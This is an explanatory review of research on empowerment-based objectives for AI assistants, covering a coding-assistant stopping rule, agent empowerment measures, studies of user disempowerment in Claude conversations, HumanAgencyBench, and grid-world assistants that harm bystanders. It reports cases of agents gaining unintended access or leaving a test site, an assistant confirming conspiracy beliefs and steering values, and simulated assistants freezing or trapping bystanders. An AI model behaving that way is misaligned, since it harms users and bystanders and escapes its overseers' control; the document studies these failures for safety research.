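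Coding assistants often suggest a large block of code that is mostly right. The programmer accepts it and then spends time fixing the part the assistant guessed wrong. The Empower method trains an assistant to write only what the programmer would obviously write next. Predictable text reveals little about what the programmer has decided, so the programmer loses little by letting the assistant write it. The assistant should stop where the text becomes hard to predict, because the programmer is probably making a choice there.

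### The stopping rule

Training starts from finished programs. The method picks a random point in a program and treats everything before it as what the person has typed so far. A language model then estimates the probability of each token that follows, a token being a word, part of a word or a symbol. Multiplying these probabilities gives the cumulative likelihood of the continuation. The method keeps the longest continuation whose cumulative likelihood stays above a threshold:

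$$i^*=\max\{\,i:\;-\log_2\hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i}\mid \ell_{1:n})<\eta\,\}$$

Here ℓ₁:ₙ is the text so far, π̂ is the language model's estimate and i is the number of tokens in the continuation. The number η is a limit on surprise, in bits, and corresponds to a probability threshold of 2^(−η).

Suppose a programmer has typed `for i in`, and the program continues as follows, with invented probabilities:

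| Next token | Probability | Cumulative likelihood | Surprise so far (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `range` | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| `(` | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| `n` | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| `):` | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| `total` | 0.20 | 0.13 | 2.97 |
| `+=` | 0.60 | 0.08 | 3.71 |
| `price` | 0.30 | 0.02 | 5.44 |

In their simulations, the researchers set η to 0.32, which gives a threshold of about 0.80. The rule then keeps `range(` and leaves the programmer to decide how many times the loop repeats. In their study with people, they set η to 4, which lowers the threshold to about 0.06. The rule then keeps everything up to `+=`, so the programmer decides only what to add to the total.

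The researchers fine-tune the assistant, or train it further, on these shortened continuations. It learns from them where to stop, so it doesn't calculate a threshold while someone is using it.

Because the budget covers the whole continuation, the rule limits the continuation's length as well as the decisions the assistant can make. If every token is 99% predictable, a budget of 0.32 bits runs out after 22 tokens, even if the programmer has nothing to decide. A budget of 4 bits lets the assistant settle three choices between equally likely alternatives.

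### How much of empowerment is left

The researchers connect the rule to effective empowerment through an upper bound. If a is the programmer's next token and ℓ⁺ is the later text, then

$$I(a;\ell^+\mid\ell)=H(a\mid\ell)-H(a\mid\ell^+,\ell)\le H(a\mid\ell)$$

A token's influence can't exceed its entropy, so writing predictable text would give the programmer little empowerment. The paper estimates this entropy from the surprise of the one token that actually appears in the program, and acknowledges that this is a rough approximation.

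In this setting, the bound loses the penalty for unreliable outcomes that made empowerment a measure of control. A typed token normally stays in the text, so anyone who reads the later text knows which token it was, and the subtracted penalty is zero. The bound then measures only how unpredictable the token is, which is much the same as Franzmeyer and colleagues' immediate choice, so a confused programmer can score higher than one who knows what to do.

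Estimating entropy from a single token also causes a problem. Suppose 90% of programmers choose one option and 10% choose another. The entropy is 0.47 bits, but the surprise is 0.15 bits if the program in the training data uses the common option and 3.32 bits if it uses the rare one. With η at 0.32, the rule keeps the common option and cuts the text before the rare one. The assistant therefore learns to make this choice as most programmers would.

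That can be harmful because predictable choices can be important. A single predictable symbol can determine whether a loop includes the last item in a list, while a variable's name may be hard to predict but matter little. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* proves more generally that the interface with the highest empowerment may offer unlimited influence over details that are worthless for every goal the person might have.

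Empower still aims to help without knowing the goal. The model that estimates the probabilities is given only the code so far, not the problem it should solve, although the instructions to the assistants in the experiments do tell them to infer what the person wants to write next. But nothing checks whether the programmer can achieve more after a suggestion than before it. Empower is therefore better understood as a stopping rule inspired by empowerment than as a way of maximising it.

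### Simulated programmers

The researchers first tested Empower on 554 competitive programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. A large language model played the programmer, and a smaller one played the assistant. At each turn, the programmer accepted or rejected a suggestion, or declared the program finished. If it continued, it wrote up to ten tokens of its own.

The baselines included untrained assistants, with and without a limit on suggestion length, and assistants fine-tuned on continuations of fixed or random length. The table shows how often the finished program passed every test.

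| Simulated programmer | Assistant | With Empower | With the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower came first in every row, although its lead of two percentage points in the fifth row is within the margin of error. It also came first on a combined score that rewarded correct programs and deducted for the amount of text the programmer had to read and write. The paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, but in the full results the average across the three assistants is between 88% and 117%, depending on the baseline and the simulated programmer. Only the largest single comparison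 comes close to 192%.

The programmer's acceptance rate was a poor guide to how many problems it solved. With Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer and Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant, the programmer accepted 54% of suggestions from an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens and 32% of those from Empower, but solved far more problems with Empower.

Two features of the simulation probably helped Empower. The simulated programmer could not change existing code, so it was stuck with any accepted suggestion that went too far, whereas a real programmer would delete the mistake. The model that played the programmer had also written the programs used to train the assistant, so the assistant had learned to predict the same writer it was helping. The tables include no results for the programmer working alone, so they do not show how much any assistant helped.

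### Eighteen people

Eighteen people then tried two assistants, both using Llama-3.1-8B. One was trained with Empower, with η set to 4. The other had no Empower training, and its suggestions were limited to 20 tokens. The researchers chose this pair because people in a pilot study tended to prefer them. Each participant worked on one of two short Python problems, such as simulating a player who walks on a grid with squares of lava. They worked on it alone for 25 minutes, then with each assistant for up to 15 minutes. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which.

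| Measure | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would most enjoy using it | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found it more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The differences in enjoyment, acceptance and deletion were statistically significant, but the difference in relevance was not. Empower had a higher acceptance rate but made fewer suggestions, so people accepted about 17 of its suggestions and about 21 of the other assistant's.

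These results are good evidence that people found Empower less annoying. They are weaker evidence for the stopping rule, because Empower's suggestions were about half as long, and people might have liked any assistant that wrote less. The researchers did not compare it with an assistant trained only to be brief. They also report no success rate for the human participants and did not measure whether people made the important decisions themselves.

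### From a line of code to a whole program

Many programmers now use agents that edit several files, run commands and build a complete feature from a short request. The Empower researchers suggest that such an agent could take any action that a person would predictably take. They tested their method only on competitive programming, where the problem statement already specifies what the program must do.

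A request for ordinary software leaves out much of what matters. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes a programmer who wants to restrict who can see what on a website for reviewing academic papers. A typical agent writes a plan that hides the reviewers' names from the authors. The plan looks sensible and the programmer accepts it, without noticing that the agent has also decided to let reviewers see who wrote each paper. A stopping rule could miss this decision too, because the plan contains no surprising text at the point where the programmer should have had a choice.

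Their system, Aporia, asks about such choices before it writes any code. It asks yes-or-no questions with arguments for both answers, keeps the programmer's decisions in an editable list, and writes tests to check that the code follows each one. In a study with 14 programmers, their understanding of their program matched the code more closely with Aporia than with an ordinary planning agent. The Empower researchers had avoided questions because questions interrupt people. Kasibatla and colleagues see some interruption as useful because it makes people think. But too many questions at once overwhelmed their pilot participants, so they settled on five.

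The harm a mistake could do matters as well. *Empower*'s rule would let an assistant write a command that deletes a database if that was the obvious next step. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) reports that 36% of the agent workflows it examined include human approval, mostly for actions that are destructive, financial or external, or that affect a live system. It recommends requiring approval at the irreversible step, because people too readily trust plans that look plausible.

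A single threshold would also give every programmer the same degree of control. The developers surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026) did not want that, and the coding agent it describes learns from past interactions when to consult each developer. An agent that writes whole programs would therefore have to consider the consequences of a choice and the programmer's wishes, neither of which predictability measures.

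### Measuring the agent's own influence

Such agents have considerable influence of their own. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measures the effective empowerment of the agent instead of the person. The purpose is to assess how capable an agent is without writing goals for it to achieve. The paper adapts the contrastive method to text by first converting each observation and action into a list of numbers, so that descriptions of the same situation get similar lists.

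In two text games where researchers could calculate the true values, the empowerment estimates ranked situations in nearly the right order, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 means the same order. When the agents were no longer told to reason step by step before acting, their empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a grid game and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

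On realistic websites, empowerment rose with task performance in three of four domains, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The two were unrelated in online shopping, where the difficulty was reasoning about prices rather than reaching the right page. Across all four domains combined, the correlation was only 0.39.

Useless activity could also produce high empowerment scores. One model did badly on tasks in a copy of Reddit but had high empowerment because it left the test site and browsed the real internet in 40% of its attempts. In a customer-service test where every model failed at least 93% of the tasks, the smaller models had higher empowerment because they invented invalid commands. These produced a variety of error messages, which changed what the agent saw next without helping the customer.

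The result most relevant to human control comes from a test in which Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so that an agent had to find the username and password on a hidden page. GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.09. The negative value is possible only because the method is approximate. The task gave no reward for logging in, so a monitor might use this signal to detect when an agent gains access that nobody intended it to have.

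But an agent can also gain control by changing what a person believes or decides, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't capture this. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only talk gains control as its user stops questioning its answers, and that the answers affect how quickly this happens. Testing single answers before launch would miss this gradual change.

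### What people hand over in conversation

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this kind of control in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. The paper treats a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't match their values.

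Since a conversation rarely reveals a person's true values, the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, and another rated the potential in the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a fairly loose standard with only four levels.

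Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. For example, Claude might confirm that a person was the target of a conspiracy. Severe potential to distort value judgements and severe potential to distort actions were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. The researchers estimate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

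They also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations people appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they had acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates could well be higher, since people may never notice the problem or may not return to report it.

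About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% in software development, which made up around 40% of all use. The Empower researchers tested their coding assistant in one of the safest settings by this measure.

Empowerment could miss most of these cases. Somebody who sends a message that Claude wrote could still have written their own, so their channel capacity is unchanged. Effective empowerment might be low for a person who accepts every suggestion, because their behaviour becomes predictable, but it would be just as low for someone whose assistant was always right. A false belief may not lower either score, because people can still act on it in ways that have large effects on their future. Some of the people who believed in conspiracies ended relationships or moved house.

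Sharma and colleagues' definition has the opposite gap, since a prisoner who sees their situation clearly and acts on their own values counts as empowered, however few options they have. The two kinds of measure are therefore complementary, and an assistant could do well on one but fail on the other.

The researchers examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of positive ratings than average, as did those in which people had actually adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average where people had acted against their values, probably because many of them had expressed regret. Since people may also like an assistant that takes decisions away from them, these results weaken any argument from user approval, including the preference for Empower in the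 study of eighteen people.

The share of rated interactions with the potential to disempower users rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why, since the people who leave ratings may have changed too. They also tested whether a preference model, which developers use to reward answers that people are likely to prefer, would make the problem worse. On 360 artificial prompts, choosing the model's highest-rated answer barely changed the rate of disempowering answers, so training on preferences may not cause the problem but doesn't seem to solve it.

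### Six behaviours that support agency

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, test assistants directly instead of waiting for problems to appear in use. They define human agency as the capacity to deliberately shape one's future by acting in one's environment, and test six behaviours they think support it. A language model wrote 500 test messages for each behaviour. Another model, o3, scored the assistants' answers, deducting points for specific faults. The table gives average scores across 25 assistants.

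| Behaviour | What a good answer does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for crucial information that the user left out | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respects an unusual value that the user has stated | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false statement without being asked | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
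| Encourage learning | Guides a student without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to act as a partner or personal adviser | 33.0% |

An assistant that was good at one behaviour could be bad at another. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but scored lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%. When users said they cared more about something odd, such as palindromes, the models often steered them towards conventional benefits such as money. xAI's models scored highest on correcting misinformation (50.6%) and lowest on deferring decisions (17.8%).

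Newer models were better in some areas and worse in others. Several released in 2025 scored between 62% and 81% on clarifying questions, which most older models almost never asked. But on social boundaries, Anthropic's models fell from around 90% for Claude 3.5 to between 12% and 24% for Claude 4.

Some of the six behaviours require an assistant to resist the user's request. In the tests of important decisions, the user asks the assistant to decide and gives reasons, such as stress. Refusing may protect the user's control over their life, but it also overrides a choice they have just made. Sharma and colleagues do not regard deference as disempowering in itself, since people reasonably defer to doctors. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their own choices are open to dispute and warn developers against treating the scores as a target or a leaderboard.

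They checked the marking with 468 people, who often disagreed with one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between one person and the average of the others was 0.32, while agreement between o3 and the human average was 0.58. Each test also consists of a single message and reply, whereas the patterns of dependence that Sharma and colleagues found often developed over dozens of exchanges.

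## An assistant that takes control away from bystanders

Researchers judged the assistants described so far by their effect on the people using them. But homes, hospitals and offices also contain people the assistant does not serve. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* describes a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager. The manager's colleagues find it harder to arrange their own meetings, although nothing in the assistant's objective is directed against them.

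The conclusions of this work changed between versions. A one-page conference abstract, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), announced extensions of empowerment that would help one person without harming another. In November 2025, Yang and colleagues posted a full paper, *When Empowerment Disempowers*, in which protecting the bystander left the user worse off. They had designed the grids by hand, and they attributed the problem to objectives that ignore people's goals.

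The latest version, which has a new title, adds a theorem and hundreds of computer-generated layouts. It also tests an assistant that knows the user's goal, and this assistant disempowered bystanders in even more layouts than the empowerment-based one did. The disempowerment therefore seems to come from serving one person in a shared space, rather than from empowerment objectives in particular.

### Comparison with a reference assistant

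Bystander disempowerment is a fall in the empowerment of someone the assistant does not serve, compared with what it would be under a reference assistant. To calculate it, Yang and colleagues add up the bystander's effective empowerment over time under each assistant:

$$J_B(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathcal{E}_B(S_t;\pi)\right],\qquad D_B=J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}})-J_B(\pi_A)$$

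Here π_A is the trained assistant's policy, and π_ref is the policy of the reference assistant, which acts at random. 𝓔_B is the bystander's effective empowerment in the state at time t, and γ is the discount factor. The user and the bystander follow the same policies in both cases. If D_B is positive, the trained assistant disempowers the bystander.

A bystander can gain control during an episode and still count as disempowered. Suppose they start with 1 bit of control, then average 1.2 bits over 50 steps with the trained assistant and 1.5 bits with the reference assistant. Without discounting, D_B is 50 × (1.5 − 1.2) = 15 bits.

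An assistant that leaves every room reachable but determines when a bystander gets into each one would reduce the bystander's effective empowerment. Several earlier measures of side effects would not detect this because they depend only on which states remain reachable.

### When losses outweigh gains

The theorem in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* concerns trade-off actions. Compared with the reference assistant, such an action raises the user's total empowerment by at least δ_U and lowers the bystander's by at least δ_B, where both numbers are positive. The theorem uses two more quantities:

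- η is how much more often the trained assistant chooses trade-off actions than the reference assistant would in the same states, added up over time with the usual discount.
- ε is the most that the bystander could gain from everything else the trained assistant does.

The theorem states that

$$\eta\,\delta_B>\varepsilon\quad\Longrightarrow\quad D_B>0$$

For example, if η is 3 and the bystander loses at least 0.4 bits from each trade-off action, they lose at least 1.2 bits in total. If they gain at most 1 bit elsewhere, they lose overall. The user's gain does not appear in the inequality and only determines which harmful actions an assistant trained to help the user has a reason to take.

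However, this addition can count the same loss more than once, because the loss from each action already includes everything that follows under the trained assistant. Suppose an assistant lets a bystander out of a locked room into a yard, then keeps the yard gate shut at every later step because this helps the user. The reference assistant would have opened the gate, but it would never have unlocked the room. The bystander is better off with the trained assistant, yet the repeated losses at the gate can add up to more than the gain from unlocking the room. The theorem would then wrongly imply disempowerment. One way to avoid this would be to measure each action's effect as if the reference assistant took over at the next step.

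Even with that repair, a designer couldn't use the theorem alone to identify which buildings or tasks are risky. It relates the total loss to the losses from single actions, but someone still has to find out how often an assistant takes such actions.

### Four kinds of assistant

The researchers built a set of simulated environments called Disempower-Grid. Each is a 5-by-5 grid with walls, boxes, an assistant and two simulated people, a user and a bystander. The people take the shortest path to their goals. Each receives a reward of 1 on arrival, and a new goal then appears elsewhere. They can't walk through boxes, but the assistant can move the boxes.

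A program generated 100 layouts for each of four assistant capabilities. In every layout, the user started out enclosed by boxes and the bystander had a clear path to a goal, so the assistant always had something to do for the user and the bystander always had something to lose. One assistant learned to maximise the user's empowerment over a three-step horizon, without seeing either person's goal. Yang and colleagues compared it with an assistant they label "goal inference". They gave that assistant the user's goal, so the comparison leaves out the mistakes that real goal inference would make.

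The table shows the share of layouts in which each assistant disempowered the bystander.

| Assistant's abilities | Maximises user's empowerment | "Goal inference" (knows user's goal) |
|---|---|---|
| Has a body and moves adjacent boxes (two versions) | 43% and 56% | 49% and 61% |
| Has no body and moves any box | 31% | 58% |
| Has no body, moves any box and can freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

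Each figure comes from 100 layouts, so the sampling error is about five percentage points. The fall from 31% to 27% is therefore no evidence that an empowerment-maximising assistant becomes safer when it can freeze people. The two objectives differed clearly only when the assistant had no body, and did about equally badly when it had one.

These percentages don't measure how much control the bystanders lost, and the paper sets no minimum loss for a layout to count. If any loss counts, an assistant with no systematic effect on the bystander could appear to disempower them in up to half the layouts by chance, which makes rates around 50% hard to interpret. Under the same assumption, a rate of 27% would mean that bystanders usually had at least as much control as with a random assistant. The 96% rate is too high for chance to explain.

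### How bystanders lose control

Bystanders lost control in four ways. First, an assistant with a body could stand on the bystander's goal. In the empowerment calculation, the goal is just one cell among many, so blocking it counts as a small loss even if it is the only thing the bystander wants.

Second, the assistant could create a bottleneck. In a grid from the first version of the paper, it pushed a box to the right and shut the bystander in a hallway. Stepping aside without touching the box would have helped the user just as much. The assistant could have pulled the box back, but its objective did not reward doing so.

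Third, the assistant could leave the bystander trapped. This counts as disempowerment partly because the baseline is a random assistant, which sometimes moves the right box by accident. An assistant that never moves it does worse than that baseline, whether or not it trapped the bystander.

Finally, some assistants could freeze the bystander. In the first version, a freeze lasted four steps, and the assistant used it more often as training went on, although its only reward was the user's empowerment. The user had more empowerment when the assistant froze the bystander more often.

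Limiting the assistant's abilities did not solve the problem in these hand-designed grids. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them helped the user less, yet disempowered the bystander about as much. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* suggests that a suitable objective matters more, since it could let a more capable assistant help the user while harming others less.

The different horizons may explain why the empowerment-maximising assistant froze bystanders less often than the one that knew the goal. Over three steps, freezing the bystander adds to the user's options only if the bystander is close enough to get in the way, and moving boxes away from a trapped user adds far more. For an assistant that knows the goal, anyone who might later cross the user's path is an obstacle, and its objective does not penalise freezing them.

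### Random moves and small rooms

The program estimates a person's empowerment in four steps:

1. It simulates the person taking one of their possible actions while everyone else acts at random.
2. For the other two steps of the horizon, everybody acts at random, including the person and the assistant.
3. It records the person's final position and repeats the simulation many times for each possible first action.
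4. It calculates how much the final position reveals about the first action, treating all first actions as equally likely.

This differs from the definition, which measures the bystander's control with the trained assistant present. The estimate reflects what the assistant has already done to the grid but not what it would do next. If an assistant always shut a door when the bystander came near, the bystander's score would not fall until the door was shut.

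A random reference assistant isn't neutral either. It may block the bystander, which makes the trained assistant look better, or free them by luck, which makes the trained assistant look worse. Comparing with an assistant that stands still, or with no assistant at all, might give different rates. Some reference is still useful, since in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), an agent that compared its effects with those of a baseline policy avoided both side effects and needless interference in its surroundings. For a household robot, the natural reference is probably the home without the robot, because that is what the other residents would otherwise have.

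The simulated people also never adapt to the assistant. A real bystander might reduce the harm by asking the robot to move or push the box back, or increase it by learning to keep away from the robot and giving up part of the room. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real people may change their behaviour after repeatedly losing control, and leave this to later work.

Three agents and several boxes in 25 cells are bound to get in one another's way. In the first version, the researchers say that disempowerment requires a bottleneck, such as a hallway that only one agent can pass through at a time. The theorem does not require one, and even something as abstract as a shared calendar could have bottlenecks. But the researchers tested only grids, so their rates are weak evidence of how often a scheduling assistant or a hospital robot would cause the same harm.

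### Adding the bystander to the objective

The obvious remedy is to count the bystander's control as well. Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise J_U + J_B, where J_U is the user's total empowerment, calculated in the same way as the bystander's. They credit this idea to van der Heiden and colleagues, who instead defined joint empowerment as the channel capacity from all the agents' combined actions to the next state.

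They tested the sum on 110 variations of one hand-designed grid. The walls, boxes and starting positions stayed the same, but the locations of the goals changed, as did the location of a key that a person had to collect before entering a goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of the variations. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant could not block it with the box. The harm occurred whether or not the two people had the same goal, so it came from the shape of the room rather than from a conflict between their aims.

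In those 106 layouts, the assistant that maximised the sum increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. (An appendix to the first version swaps the two results, with an increase in 51 layouts and none in 55.) The increases were small. According to the same appendix, the bystander's empowerment averaged 2.08% above its level with a random assistant in the layouts where it rose, and 0.59% below that level in the others. Maximising the sum therefore mostly prevented harm to the bystander and added little to their control.

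The bystander also collected significantly more reward than with the assistant that served only the user, but the user collected significantly less. In the original grid, both still did better than with a random assistant. The first version of the paper expresses doubt that an objective that reduces the user's reward in this way is effective assistance. The latest version is more favorable, suggesting that such an assistant may be better aligned with society's values, and leaves open whose interests it should serve.

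The result is encouraging but narrow, because the 106 layouts are all versions of the same room. The sum gave the two people equal weight. A smaller weight on the bystander might have protected them with less disadvantage to the user, but the experiment does not test this. With more bystanders, the assistant would need to know what each of them can do.

Another approach is to penalise harm without rewarding help. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, gave an agent extra reward for leaving others able to do well after it had finished. One version counts each benefit only up to its level at the start:

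$$\min\big(V(s'),\,V(s_0)\big)$$

V is the future reward another person can expect, s₀ is the starting state and s′ is the state in which the agent finishes. The agent loses reward for leaving the other person worse off but gains none for leaving them better off.

One could apply the same cap to empowerment by maximising J_U + min(J_B, J_B(π_ref)). The assistant would then have no reason to give up the user's control to raise the bystander's above the reference level. It could still harm the bystander if the user gained more than the bystander lost. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues note a similar weakness in their own version, where the agent's best policy might still be to cause some harm and do just enough good to offset it.

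They also propose a version that counts only the person who would be worst off, so benefits to others cannot make up for that person's losses. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* builds a similar concern for inequality into a measure of the power of everyone the AI affects.

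## A measure of human power built from goals and fairness axioms

An assistant that adds the bystander's empowerment to the user's has a reason to protect both, but somebody still has to decide how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain. Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, address this in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They listed conditions, or axioms, that they thought a measure of human power should satisfy, and worked out which formulas satisfy them. Their objective is meant for a robot that affects any number of people and doesn't try to guess what any of them wants. It builds on an objective from their earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which they had tested in a small simulated grid.

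They object that channel capacity describes one person at a time and ignores people's goals and mistakes. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, which Heitzig co-wrote, shows what can happen when a measure ignores goals. In its example, a person has three moves and might have any of four goals. Under one robot policy, the person can flip seven switches unrelated to the goals, but the robot blocks the way to all four goals. Under the other, the switches are frozen and the person can reach whichever goal they choose. The person's empowerment is 9 bits under the first policy and 3.70 bits under the second, so a robot that maximised empowerment would leave them unable to reach any of the goals.

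### From a single goal to a person's power

A goal here is a set of states of the world, such as all the states in which the kitchen is clean. Goal-attainment capability is the discounted probability that a person, acting as people do act, would reach a given goal if they had it:

$$C_h^g(s)=\mathbf{1}[s\in g]+\mathbf{1}[s\notin g\cup S^{\top}]\;\gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\big[C_h^g(s')\big]$$

The person is h, the goal is g, the current state is s and the next state is s′. The indicator **1** equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise, and S^⊤ is the set of final states. Capability is 1 if the goal already holds and 0 if the state is final and the goal doesn't hold. Otherwise it is the average capability one step later, multiplied by a discount γ_h between 0 and 1. If γ_h is 0.99 and a person has an 80% chance of reaching a goal in exactly three steps, their capability is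 0.8 × 0.99³, or about 0.78. The average depends on how a person with that goal would act, what other people do and the robot's policy.

Six axioms constrain this formula. For example, capability must be zero exactly when the goal is out of reach, and it must stay below 1 until the person reaches the goal, because they might stop caring about it before then. The axioms don't fully determine the formula, since they would also allow the robot to transform capabilities before averaging them. Heitzig and Potham chose the plain average with a constant discount for its simplicity, which they describe as a pragmatic choice.

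Individual power combines a person's capabilities for all the goals they might have:

$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_{g}C_h^g(s)^{\zeta}$$

A person who can bring about any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power, as with empowerment. Because the parameter ζ is greater than 1, uncertain goals contribute less. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit of power. A choice between two coin tosses with four different outcomes gives the person a 50% chance of whichever outcome they want, so their power is log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits.

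Three axioms account for most of this formula. Delay invariance requires that slowing everything down equally not change which of two situations gives a person more power, which leads to the exponent ζ. Composition additivity requires power in two unconnected situations to add up, which leads to the logarithm. Reliability preference requires power to rise when capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, which makes ζ greater than 1.

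The preference for reliability can disadvantage people with unusual goals. Suppose everyone in a town has a 90% chance of reaching goal A and a 30% chance of reaching goal B. A robot can raise the first to 100% by lowering the second to 20%. With ζ = 2, each resident's sum rises from 0.90 to 1.04, so all of them count as more powerful, including the few who want B. The robot treats every possible goal as equally important and ignores who has which, so a fair division of power between people would not protect this minority.

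The designer has to choose ζ. Heitzig and Potham favour 2, mainly because it makes the scale symmetrical. With k possible outcomes, power then ranges from log₂ k bits, when the person decides the outcome, to −log₂ k bits, when all outcomes are equally likely whatever the person does. This symmetry is not evidence of how much people value reliability.

### Goals that come about anyway

Capability measures how likely a person is to reach a goal if they pursue it, without comparing this to how likely they would be to reach it if they didn't. For example, a passenger on a fixed tour of four rooms has no say in where they go. If being in each room is a possible goal, the passenger still has 1.96 bits of power in the first room, with γ_h = 0.99 and ζ = 2. Someone who could go straight from that room to any other would have 1.98 bits.

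In 2025 Heitzig and Potham recommended defining goals so that each possible course of events fulfils exactly one of them, which rules out the tour. The newer axioms require only that every state belong to at least one goal, so designers would have to add the stricter condition themselves.

*Goal Revelation* offers another way to separate pursuit from luck. It uses two averages: P, the share of attempts in which people reach the goal they are pursuing, and K, the number of goals that come about in an attempt, whether or not anyone intended them. With N possible goals, each equally likely, the score is

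$$d=P\log_2\frac{P}{K/N}+(1-P)\log_2\frac{1-P}{1-K/N}$$

K/N is how often a goal would come about by chance. On the tour, all four goals come about every time, so P is 1, K/N is 1 and the score is zero. If someone instead enters one room of their choice out of four, P is 1, K/N is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. A positive score is good only if P is greater than K/N, because the score is also positive when people reliably fail to get what they want. The paper proposes the score for monitoring how much power the users of a deployed system retain, not as a training reward. This monitoring requires someone who can label the users' goals.

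### Comparing power with empowerment

Proposition 3 of *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* relates individual power to channel capacity. It covers a single choice by one person who never makes mistakes, where every possible outcome is a goal. If ζ = 1, individual power is then at least as high as empowerment. The faulty lever from earlier, which lights the wrong lamp 10% of the time, gives log₂(0.9 + 0.9), or 0.85 bits of power, and 0.53 bits of empowerment. For larger ζ, the proposition replaces empowerment with a lower figure that penalises unreliable outcomes more heavily:

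$$\mathfrak{E}^{\zeta}=\max_{p(a)}\big(I(A;S)-(\zeta-1)H(S\mid A)\big)$$

With ζ = 2, the lever gives 0.70 bits of power, and this penalised empowerment is only 0.06 bits.

The inequality can fail when the person makes mistakes. Two reliable buttons with different effects always give 1 bit of empowerment. If the person presses the one they want only 80% of the time, their power at ζ = 1 is log₂(0.8 + 0.8), or 0.68 bits. The inequality can also fail when some outcomes are not goals, as with the seven switches. The authors expect a similar inequality to hold for sequences of choices, but they have proved it only for a single choice.

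Empowerment and individual power often rank situations differently, even under conditions that favour agreement. *Goal Revelation* reports a simulation of 50,000 random situations in which an error-free person chose once among eight actions with five possible outcomes, all of them goals. The rank correlation between the two measures averaged 0.58.

### How many options to offer

Human error gives the robot a reason to limit a person's options. Suppose a robot can offer a menu of any length, with each option leading to a different goal. The person is Boltzmann-rational, so they are more likely to choose the option they want than any particular wrong one, by a factor of e^β. With k options, they choose correctly with probability

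$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+k-1}$$

Each new option adds a goal but also another chance to make a mistake. Individual power is highest when

$$k=\frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

For β = 3 and ζ = 2, this gives about 19 options. A robot that maximised channel capacity would keep adding options indefinitely.

| Options | Chance of choosing the one they want | Individual power (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
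|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 | 2.32 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 | 4.25 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 | 6.64 |

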